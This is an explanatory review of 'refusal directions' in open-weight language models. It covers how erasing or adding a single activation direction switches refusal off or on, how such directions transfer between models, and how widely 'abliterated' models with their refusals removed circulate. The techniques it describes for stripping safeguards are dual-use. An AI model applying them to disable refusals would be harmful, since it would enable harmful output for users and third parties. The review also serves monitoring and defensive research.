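# Safety directions shared across open-weight models: who gains, and should developers make them less alike?

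## What is a safety direction, and in what sense can models share one?

A safety direction is a line through the space of a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) along which a safety-relevant trait varies, such as whether the model refuses a request. Researchers have found such directions in many open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, as operators of closed services do, but cannot recall the weights once published or control what people do to the copies.

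Researchers have known since 2024 that refusal in many open-weight models depends on a rather simple internal structure, and that the same method can find it in each of them. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can therefore reuse a method that worked on another model, as can someone who wants to monitor a model for signs of misuse or repair weakened refusals. Which of them gains more, and whether developers should make their models less alike, depends on exactly what the models have in common.

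### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands long. These lists are called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Much research on the inner workings of language models assumes that many concepts correspond to directions, so that a point further along the vector represents more of the concept.

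A probe detects a concept in a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in a direction, then adds up the products to get a score. Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. Whoever runs the model adds the direction to its activations, or limits how far the activations can move along it, and the model continues its computation with the changed activations.

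The usual way to find a direction for refusal is to compare averages:

r = mean(activations on refused requests) − mean(activations on answered requests)

Researchers call this the difference in means. They often sort requests by whether they are harmful rather than by whether the model refuses them, since a well-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. The two ways of sorting give related but not identical vectors. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) computed one direction that separates harmful from benign requests and another that separates the harmful requests a model refused from those it complied with. Across five models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.69 and 0.86, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

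Suppose a toy model with three numbers per activation refuses two requests and answers two others, with the activations below. The refused requests average (4, 2, 5) and the answered ones (1, 2, 1), so the difference is r = (3, 0, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is used for scoring. The first refused request, for instance, scores 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2.

| Request | Activation | Score along r |
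|---|---|---|
| Refused request 1 | (5, 1, 4) | 6.2 |
| Refused request 2 | (3, 3, 6) | 6.6 |
| Answered request 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1.2 |
| Answered request 2 | (0, 3, 2) | 1.6 |
| New request | (2, 7, 1) | 2.0 |
| New request after adding r | (5, 7, 5) | 7.0 |

The new request scores 2.0, close to the answered requests, so a probe with its cut-off halfway between the groups would predict that the model will answer. Adding r raises the score to 7.0, close to the refused requests. If the direction controls refusal, the model will now refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. The middle number varies from request to request, perhaps with the topic, but its average is the same in both groups, so r is zero there. The middle number therefore doesn't affect the score, and adding r doesn't change it.

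Real activations are messier because the examples within each group also scatter, more along some axes than others. The difference in means ignores this scatter. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) examined how much that matters for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families. They built a continuous range of directions, from the plain difference in means to a version corrected for the scatter. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best directions for detection, or probes, reached 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. But for the same disturbance to unrelated text, the best probe for truthfulness moved the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as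 the difference in means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Neither concept is refusal, but a safety direction that detects a trait well may likewise be a poor way to change it.

### The 2024 finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends on one direction. They studied 13 openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions.

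Any two groups of activations have some difference in means, so finding one proves little. The paper therefore relies mainly on two causal tests. To test whether a model needs the direction in order to refuse, Arditi and colleagues erased it from the model's activations, and the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. To test whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal, they added it while the model processed harmless requests, and the model began to refuse those. Both tests succeeded in all 13 models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that erasing the direction changed benchmark scores little, except on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Refusal thus seemed removable without much damage to other abilities, and people soon began removing it from released models, under the name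 "abliteration".

It is less clear why refusal depends so much on one direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model back to its training. The refusals in the training data tend to open with the same few words, and Labunets links this repetition to training updates that are concentrated in a narrow part of the activation space. A single case study can't show whether this holds for larger models, but if it does, refusal depends on one direction partly because of how developers happen to write refusals.

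### One direction or several?

Wollschläger and colleagues later found that a model can have many refusal directions. They searched with an optimisation method, without relying on averages alone, and found cones of vectors that control refusal much as the 2024 direction does. A cone is the set of all blends of a few basis vectors in which no vector gets a negative weight. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled vectors worked badly as the number of dimensions increased. The larger Qwen models supported larger cones than the smaller ones, and the researchers tentatively suggest that this is because longer activations leave room for more separate directions.

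Several vectors might still act on the same mechanism, even if they are at right angles to each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one refusal direction, a second one perpendicular to it also weakened in the later layers, because the layers in between combine values non-linearly. They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at each layer. Several refusal directions met this condition, though those found later in the search had less effect on refusal. This suggests that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal.

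Another complication is that models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and benign requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet when the researchers steered three models along the directions, nearly all of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. For instance, the direction for incomplete questions produced curt expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced moral judgements and professional disclaimers.

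To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features. The categories all draw on a common core of refusal features, along with many narrower features for particular styles and subjects. Pushing activations along any of the directions activates the core. Erasing a direction is more selective, since models without the safety direction still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the test requests that were unanswerable for other reasons, such as missing information.

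Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by comparing closely matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set share a topic and form. The model should refuse one because nobody could know the answer (for example, because the subject is fictional) and another because an answer would be unsafe or improper. The other two are nearly identical versions of these that the model should answer. In six models, three of which were retrained versions of the other three, the researchers computed the shift from answering to refusing for both kinds of refusal. The two shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best.

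The two kinds of refusal overlap considerably, but not equally in both directions. Probes that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge prompts correctly. Probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 percent of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. The features specific to each kind of refusal appeared mostly in the last layers. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

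Detecting that a request is harmful is also different from refusing it. *Minionese*, a 2026 multilingual safety benchmark, summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. The study found that prompts that suppress refusal can leave the harmfulness signal in place, so someone building a monitor may well prefer the harmfulness direction.

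These results contradict the 2024 finding less than their titles suggest, because "is refusal one-dimensional?" combines two questions: how many directions take part in refusal, and how many are enough to control it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested the second question directly by steering a Llama and a Qwen model with one, two, three and five directions at a time. For refusals that stem from safety training, one direction gave nearly all the control, and adding more helped little. Different ways of extracting that direction gave different vectors with comparable control. Refusals outside the safety context behaved differently. When an instruction told the model to decline everything, even five directions failed to control the behaviour reliably, and the safety directions barely affected it. Two models are too few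 to settle the question, but together with the other results, they suggest that many directions take part in refusal and that any one of several is enough to control safety refusals.

One direction may be enough in conversation but not when a model acts. Gupta and colleagues studied models as agents, which can call software tools, for instance to place a trade or open a patient record. They posed each harmful request both as a plain chat message and in a version with tools, using 2,304 prompts in all, including harmless controls. Even under ordinary prompting, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools.

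The refusal direction explains part of this gap. In four of the five models, activations scored lower along the direction when tools were available, and in all five a low score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. But when Gupta and colleagues reset the score to its value in the matching chat, this prevented only some of the unsafe calls: 13 percent in Llama, 20 in Mistral, 24 in Qwen, 34 in Command R and 90 in Gemma. In most of the prevented cases the model made no call at all, and 80 percent or more of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The direction thus appears to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, so it is fairly useful for predicting unsafe calls but a crude way to prevent them.

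The same study only partly reproduced the 2024 result. Erasing the direction lowered refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama but raised them in Qwen and Gemma, and adding it had little effect in Mistral or Gemma. This is weaker evidence against Arditi and colleagues than it may seem, because Gupta and colleagues used a different rule to choose where in the network to take the direction from. At the places they chose, only Command R's direction passed the check for side effects that the 2024 paper had required. In Mistral and Gemma, however, no place they considered passed the check, so the method, though widely applicable, does not work automatically.

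### Three senses of sharing

When people say that models "share" a refusal direction, they can mean any of three things, and the differences have practical consequences.

The weakest sense of sharing is a *common procedure*. The same method, applied to each model separately, finds a usable direction in each. The 2024 paper established this for 13 models, each with its own vector computed from its own activations.

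A stronger claim is that models share a *mapped direction*, meaning that a direction found in one model works in another after translation. To build the translation, researchers run the same texts through both models and fit a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's. Sadeghi and Becker use the form h_B ≈ M h_A + b, where h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B on the same text, M is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. A steering direction is the difference between two points, so the offset cancels and the direction in B is M times the direction in A. To apply a probe from A to B, researchers translate B's activations into A's space and score them there. The texts used to fit the map don't have to be related to the concept. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes another method, which uses a set of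 anchor examples to define a common coordinate system. Researchers average the directions of several source models in that system, then reconstruct the result in an unseen model using only its activations on the anchors, without labelled examples of the behaviour.

The strongest claim is that models share an *identical vector*, meaning that the same list of numbers works in another model without translation. This happens among closely related models. Fine-tuning a chat model on specialist text often weakens its refusals, even if the text is harmless. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took the refusal directions of the original Llama 2 and Gemma 2 chat models and wrote them into the weights of five medical, legal and financial versions. In the financial version of Gemma 2, the share of harmful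 finance requests that got past the model fell from 72 to 7 percent, but the gain for the financial version of Llama 2 was barely more than one percentage point.

In a preliminary trial on the medical Llama 2, the ancestor's vector worked better than the descendant's own. An automated attack succeeded 31 percent of the time at first, 25 percent after Chhabra and colleagues strengthened the model's own direction, and 4 percent after they put in the ancestor's. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports a similar result outside safety. Vectors from instruction-tuned models also steered their base models, and in one small Gemma model they worked better than the base model's own vectors.

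The same procedure can produce different vectors in two models, even when the models perform the same computation. Suppose a second model is identical to the toy model except that its axes are turned, so that an activation (x, y, z) in the first becomes (z, y, −x) in the second. The two models give the same answers to everything. In the second, the difference in means is (4, 0, −3), which steers that model exactly as well as (3, 0, 4) steers the first. But adding (3, 0, 4) to the second model's activations changes its refusal score by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the first model's vector does not steer the second.

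Real models may differ in a similar way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, meaning that their concepts stand in similar relations to each other but the axes differ. Nothing in training pushes two separately trained models towards the same axes. Their activation vectors often differ in size too. Those of Qwen 2.5 have 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one, so a vector from one can't be added to the other's activations. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from its ancestor's weights and largely keeps the ancestor's axes.

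In the toy case, a map would correct the vector by turning it the same way as the axes. But a procedure that works on both models does not guarantee that a good map exists between them. It requires only that each model separate refused from answered requests along some line that also controls its behaviour. That line could depend more on a request's topic in one model and more on its wording in the other, and then no general map between the models would turn one direction into the other. Fitted maps are also imperfect. Those of Sadeghi and Becker accounted for 48 to 70 percent of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, and the directions lost some of their effect when mapped from one model to another.

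An attacker who holds a model's weights can run it on any text, read every activation and compute its refusal direction without translating one from another model. The attacker also doesn't need a full account of refusal, with its cones and categories, because one direction that works is enough, and Wang and colleagues found that several do. A defender who runs the model has the same access. Maps and identical vectors mainly save labour for people who look after many models and would rather not collect examples and check the result for each one.

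Giving a model a refusal vector unlike those of other models therefore does not by itself protect it against refusal removal. The turned toy model's refusal vector is at right angles to its twin's, and the common procedure finds it just as easily. To stop an attacker who has the weights, a developer would have to change how refusal works inside the model so that the procedure no longer finds a direction whose removal turns refusal off.

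## How well does a direction found in one model work in another?

Separately trained models have different axes, so a direction from one must be translated before it can be used in another. How much of its effect remains depends on the two models, the concept, and whether the direction is used to detect the concept or to change the model's behaviour.

### Fitting a map between two models

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps, which have the form h_B ≈ M h_A + b, on text unrelated to the concepts they wanted to carry over. They took 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia and used each one twice, once in full and once cut off halfway. They ran all 12,800 texts through both models and recorded one activation per text from each, at the last token and at a layer a little before the middle of the network. The map consists of the M and b that minimise

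Σ |h_B − M h_A − b|² + α |M|²

where the sum runs over the texts. The first part is the error in predicting model B's activations from model A's. The second part adds up the squares of all the entries in M. It keeps them small, because M has millions of entries and could otherwise fit accidents of the 12,800 texts. The number α sets the strength of this penalty, and Sadeghi and Becker chose it by how well the map predicted 3,200 further texts.

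A map from B back to A needs its own fit, with the models swapped, because M can't be inverted when the two models' spaces differ in size. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead fitted both maps together, adding a penalty for any activation that did not return to its starting point when mapped to the other model and back.

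Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, suggest why a linear map between two models might fit at all. Models trained on similar data may learn the same large set of features, which each model compresses linearly into its own smaller space. A map between two models would then undo one compression and apply the other. This works only if both models use the same features to the same degree on the same text. As a check, they took the features that sparse autoencoders had found in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They could predict one set linearly from the other with a much smaller error than for random matrices of the same size.

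### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

A steering vector is a difference between two points, so the forward map converts it from one model to the other. A vector δ in model A becomes M_{A→B} δ in model B.

A probe w from A has to score B's activations, which the reverse map first brings into A's space:

w · (M_{B→A} h_B + b′) = (M_{B→A}ᵀ w) · h_B + constant

The raised T stands for the transpose, the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. As the right-hand side shows, a probe w from A can be used in B without translating each activation, by multiplying w by the transpose of the map from B to A. The resulting vector, M_{B→A}ᵀ w, gives the same scores directly in B, apart from a constant that shifts them all equally and doesn't change their ranking.

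The toy model with the refusal vector (3, 0, 4) shows how the rules for steering vectors and probes differ. Its probe scores activations along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose another model does the same computation but stores the first number at double size, so that (x, y, z) becomes (2x, y, z). The steering vector's first number must also double, which gives (6, 0, 4). The probe's first weight must halve to keep the scores the same, which gives (0.3, 0, 0.8). The refused request at (5, 1, 4) is now at (10, 1, 4), and its score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, as before. Applying the forward map to the probe would instead give (1.2, 0, 0.8), which weights the first number four times too heavily.

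If two models differ only by a rotation of their axes, the probe rule and the steering rule give the same vector. Real models differ by more than a rotation, and stretching makes the two rules give different vectors. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to transfer probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17 percent of their above-chance performance, and one fell below chance. With the probe rule, they kept 86 to 91 percent. Steering vectors transferred from Gemma to the other two models had almost no effect with the probe rule, but had 62 to 81 percent of their normal effect with the steering rule.

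### Truthfulness and sentiment across three families

Sadeghi and Becker's November 2026 study is the fullest comparison of the two uses. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, giving six ordered pairs of models and twelve cases. In each case they compared the transferred direction with one computed in the receiving model.

For probes, the measure is the share of above-chance performance that remains:

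(AUROC of the carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the model's own probe − 0.5)

For steering, we measure transfer by dividing the effect of the difference-in-means vector from the other model by the effect of the receiving model's own, with both vectors scaled to disturb unrelated text equally. The effect on truthfulness is the change in how strongly the model prefers a true answer to the best false one. The effect on sentiment is the change in the odds of positive against negative words at the end of a review. Both effects can change without changing the answer the model gives.

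| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes transferred from one model to another kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. They retained less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases, the exception being sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

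Most of these results are inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance, although they seem to clearly favor probes. Sadeghi and Becker defined 80 percent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 percent as weak sharing. One case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, met their definition of a shared probe without shared steering. In two others, sentiment into Qwen from each of the other models, both the probe and steering were strongly shared. The remaining nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. The percentages are more informative than the labels because the thresholds are round numbers. Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency in three models.

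The probe figures also somewhat overstate how well the probes carry over. The models' own probes score close to 1, and near that ceiling a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the groups while its AUROC barely falls. A probe that loses a third of its separation still keeps about 85 percent of its above-chance AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker therefore recalculated the shares using the distance between the two groups' average scores, relative to the scatter within the groups. By this measure, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent and still beat steering in 9 of 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness but only three of the six for sentiment.

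Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much less well than neutral text. The choice of vector may also contribute. For sentiment, a direction partly corrected for scatter transferred better than the plain difference in means, producing 79 to 120 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own difference in means. For truthfulness, the correction made little difference. Each of the three models also appears in eight of the twelve cases, so one unusual model can affect most of the results.

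The study's third concept, "unknown", is the closest to refusal. It separates factual questions that a model got right at least once in six attempts from those it never did. Since the models declined to answer most of the second group, steering towards "unknown" mainly makes them answer "I don't know". Probes for this concept kept 89 to 96 percent of their above-chance performance between models, while steering vectors kept only 30 to 79 percent of their power to turn a model's shaky wrong answers into "I don't know" answers. The probes transferred better in all six pairs on either scale. Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety overlap considerably inside a model, so the "unknown" results are a better hint about refusal than the sentiment results, though still only a hint.

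### Why a near-zero cosine says little

Without the map, the cosine similarity between two models' directions depends on the axes each model uses, even when their activations have the same length. For example, the refusal vectors of the toy model and its turned twin have a cosine of zero.

Chance alone would also produce a cosine near zero. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that random vectors in spaces with many dimensions are likely to be nearly at right angles to each other. The cosine between two random vectors of n numbers is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.016 for vectors of 4,096 numbers. We would therefore expect a raw cosine near zero whether two models had nothing in common or differed only in their axes.

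In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) trained probes on seven models to detect one kind of attack. The cosines between the probes were below 0.02, which Mitra took as a sign that each model had its own direction. Cosines that small would not support this inference even if they were correct, and Mitra has since added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported.

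A high raw cosine between two models' directions is more informative than a low one, because chance rarely produces a high cosine in so many dimensions. A low cosine is also informative when the models are closely related, because such models largely share their axes.

There are better ways to compare unrelated models. Lee and colleagues took the vectors that each model assigns to the same 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair within a model, and checked whether the resulting tables correlated across models. Rotating a model's axes doesn't change its table, and tables can be compared even when the models differ in size. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 family. They were also high within Llama 3, at least for the vectors that turn activations into output tokens, but low within Gemma 2.

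Researchers can also map a direction into the receiving model before computing the cosine. Sadeghi and Becker did this for the difference in means and compared the result with vectors computed from shuffled labels. In 10 of 12 cases, the mapped vector was more similar to the receiving model's own vector than the shuffled-label vectors were, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81.

In the other two cases, the sentiment vectors mapped from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector. Yet they steered Gemma about 70 percent as strongly as its own did, probably because most of the length of Gemma's vector lies along axes unrelated to sentiment. For example, if only the first coordinate affects behaviour, (1, 5) and (1, −5) steer equally well, although their cosine is −0.92. Even after mapping, measuring the cosine is a poor substitute for testing the vector.

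### From small models to larger relatives

Maps should work best within a family, where models share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Chen and colleagues tested this with model stitching. They ran a text through the early layers of one model, translated the activations, let a second model finish the computation, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

The result depended on which model came first. When the larger Gemma 2 model started and the smaller one finished, the prediction error was 8 percent higher than the smaller model's own. In the opposite order, it was 39 percent higher than the larger model's own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the pair. Geometry also limits mapping from a small model to a large one. A linear map from a smaller space reaches only part of a larger one, so it can't produce every steering vector that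 is possible in the large model.

Their probes transferred well between model sizes. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter one, without retraining, as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make a model reply in a given language and transferred them between the two sizes of Gemma 2. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one computed in the target model, and for others it hardly worked. The vectors tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following instructions about format gave weaker results.

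How well a feature carries over may depend partly on what kind of feature it is. Chen and colleagues compared two GPT-2 models and found that features tied to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning carried over either very well or badly. A model has to go by the meaning of a request to refuse it for safety, so this finding gives little basis for predicting how well a refusal direction will carry over.

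Bello and colleagues had more success steering between the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They transferred vectors from the smaller model to the larger and measured how far these shifted its preference between two answers to questions about its own behaviour. On most tasks, the shifts closely followed those from the larger model's own vectors. In a small test on refusal, with 15 samples per condition, transferred and native vectors had much the same effect. Since both teams used the same pair of models, their results more likely differ because of the behaviours they tested and how they measured them. Bello and colleagues mention that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

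A map between two models can be fitted without running text through them. Lee and colleagues fitted one on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, read straight from the weights, and used it to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. The vectors covered safety-relevant traits such as sycophancy, corrigibility and refusal. The researchers say the method depends on the two models arranging their tokens similarly, and that the Gemma 2 models do not. But Bello and colleagues steered one Gemma 2 model with vectors from the other, using a map fitted on activations, so a map can work even between models that look dissimilar by one measure.

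### Reusing a vector without a map

A direction can sometimes work unchanged in a closely related model, as when the refusal directions of original chat models repaired specialised versions of those models. A test from outside safety suggests that this does not work reliably. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics while its weights stay fixed. They then moved the vectors unchanged between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics-tuned versions of the same model, in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and one of Llama 3.1.

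Across the 14 combinations, the median gain from a related model's vectors was about 34% of the gain a recipient got from its own, with a range from −34% to 94%. In the negative case, vectors from the mathematics version of the larger Qwen made the instruction-tuned version worse at mathematics. Sinii and colleagues take the results as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions. The gains are mostly positive, which would be unlikely if the directions had changed completely, but a typical loss of two thirds is a lot for models that share an ancestor.

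Vectors from the base models gave the instruction-tuned models 0.55 to 0.94 of the gain they got from their own vectors, while vectors from the instruction-tuned models gave the base models only 0.28 to 0.38. This asymmetry fits the repair results, although the mathematics models gained only about a third as much from their ancestors' vectors as from their own.

Trained vectors may also be more specific to one model than differences in means, because the training can exploit a model's quirks. In a separate experiment, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of a Qwen model. It worked largely by making the model begin its answer with the word "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement. In Llama, the corresponding vector made the word "Step" more likely.

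### Refusal across families

The maps described so far connect one layer of a model to one layer of another, and researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learn the pairing from data instead. Their network predicts each layer of the receiving model as a weighted mixture of all the layers in the other model, with weights that can vary by prompt. They trained it on about a thousand instruction-following conversations for each of the 42 ordered pairs among seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

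Layers corresponded roughly by depth, but the map for each layer drew on a band of several layers in the other model and worked less well when restricted to one. Its advantage over pairing layers by relative depth was largest between models from different families, where a fixed pairing is least plausible. Results were worst for pairs that included the Gemma model.

Their measures of map quality are relevant to the difference between reading and changing. For 81 to 85 percent of held-out prompts, the mapped activation was closer to the receiving model's true activation for that prompt than for any other. Only about three of the five most likely next tokens were the same. The two measures are on different scales, but they suggest that a map can preserve information about which prompt an activation came from better than information about what the model will do next.

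The team carried over two kinds of tool. The first, a probe that detects when a model is about to give a wrong answer to a trivia question, reached an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, which is modest but better than the alternatives. These raw scores can't be compared with Sadeghi and Becker's percentages, which measure each carried probe against a native one. The second tool was a steering vector for refusal. On three standard sets of harmful requests, vectors carried over by the learned map weakened refusals more, on average across model pairs, than vectors carried over by any rival method.

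That is direct evidence that some of the structure controlling refusal carries over between model families. However, an average over 42 pairs combines same-family and cross-family pairs and can hide pairs in which the transfer failed. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) also reports that interventions on refusal carried over in all eight model pairs tested, but it is a preprint by a single independent researcher and describes one of the target models only as an anonymized internal research model.

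### How far each kind of sharing holds

The evidence is strongest for the common procedure, despite the failures in Gupta and colleagues' agent experiments. This procedure also depends least on the models being alike, because it finds the direction separately in each one.

How well a mapped direction works depends on its use. Probes for reading a concept kept most of their performance when transferred across three model families with maps fitted on ordinary text, though only for a few concepts and in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Mapped directions for changing behaviour typically kept half to three quarters of their effect, and sometimes much less. Refusal directions transfer to some extent, but the evidence is thinner than for truthfulness or sentiment. It consists of a small test within one family, averages over many model pairs, and a preprint whose target model cannot be identified.

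The evidence supports reusing a vector unchanged only between closely related models. Even then, the results range from better than the recipient model's own vector to harmful, so anyone who does this has to test the vector on the recipient.

Directions seem to transfer better for reading a concept than for changing behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker found this for three concepts, and Chen and colleagues' probes also transferred more reliably than their steering vectors, though on different tasks and models. This makes sense because a transferred probe only has to rank texts correctly, so it can tolerate errors in the map between models that affect all texts alike. A steering vector has to act on whatever the receiving model uses to produce the behaviour, and any part of it that the map gets wrong disturbs something else.

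None of these studies transferred both a refusal probe and a refusal steering vector between the same models, so it is still unknown how much better a monitor for refusal would transfer than a means of switching it off.

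## What has a common recipe meant for removing refusals?

People have widely used the common recipe to remove refusals since 2024, and thousands of model copies with their refusals removed are now free to download. But people could remove refusals by fine-tuning before 2024, so the number of these copies doesn't show how much the common recipe contributed.

### Counting stripped models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, using a wider set of labels. The largest total is from an earlier search, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which analyses 8,608 repositories (model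 pages and their files) that matched any of 18 keywords.

| Period | What the count includes | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models labelled "abliterated" | about 600 | Michigan Public |
| October 2025 | Language models matching any of 18 keywords | 8,608 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | over 6,000 | Michigan Public |
| July 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or with a removal tool's name | over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |

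The 2025 total exceeds both later ones because the researchers' keywords included "roleplay", which can apply to a model for reasons unrelated to refusals. Only the two figures for a single label, 600 and 6,000, show a trend. Even that tenfold rise partly reflects the site's growth and the spread of a word that was new in 2024.

Repositories also outnumber distinct models, because people often repackage one stripped model in several compressed formats, each with its own page. More than half of the models in the 2025 study came in a format designed for consumer hardware.

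A label also doesn't guarantee that a model does what its publisher promises, so the researchers sent 20 of the modified models unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of them on average, and unmodified models with 19.2 percent. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The labels therefore seem broadly accurate, at least for the 20 models tested, but a model that complies can still give a wrong or useless answer.

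Actual use is the hardest thing to establish. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, not per person, and hides the count for some repositories. Someone who starts a model on a fresh rented machine may download it again each time, while a single download can serve thousands of customers if the downloader runs the model as a service. The counts do show that use is concentrated, with the top 5 percent of providers accounting for over 60 percent of downloads. Most of the thousands of repositories therefore matter little, and a rise in their number is weaker evidence of risk than a rise in the quality of the few that people use.

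### What the recipe added to fine-tuning

Removing refusals was already cheap, and left general ability mostly intact, before the common recipe existed. Models stripped of their refusals were on Hugging Face by 2023, a year before Arditi and colleagues published their finding. Their makers had trained them on conversations with the refusals deleted. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites one team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that made a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every unsafe request after about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Neither model lost much general ability.

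It isn't clear that the recipe is cheaper than fine-tuning. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, which removed the refusals of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly $4,400, and that Anthropic thinks an experienced team would need about $1,200. Both sums exceed the $200 for fine-tuning, but GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware just to run, so the difference in cost reflects the models more than the methods. A fair test would have equally skilled people try both methods on the same model.

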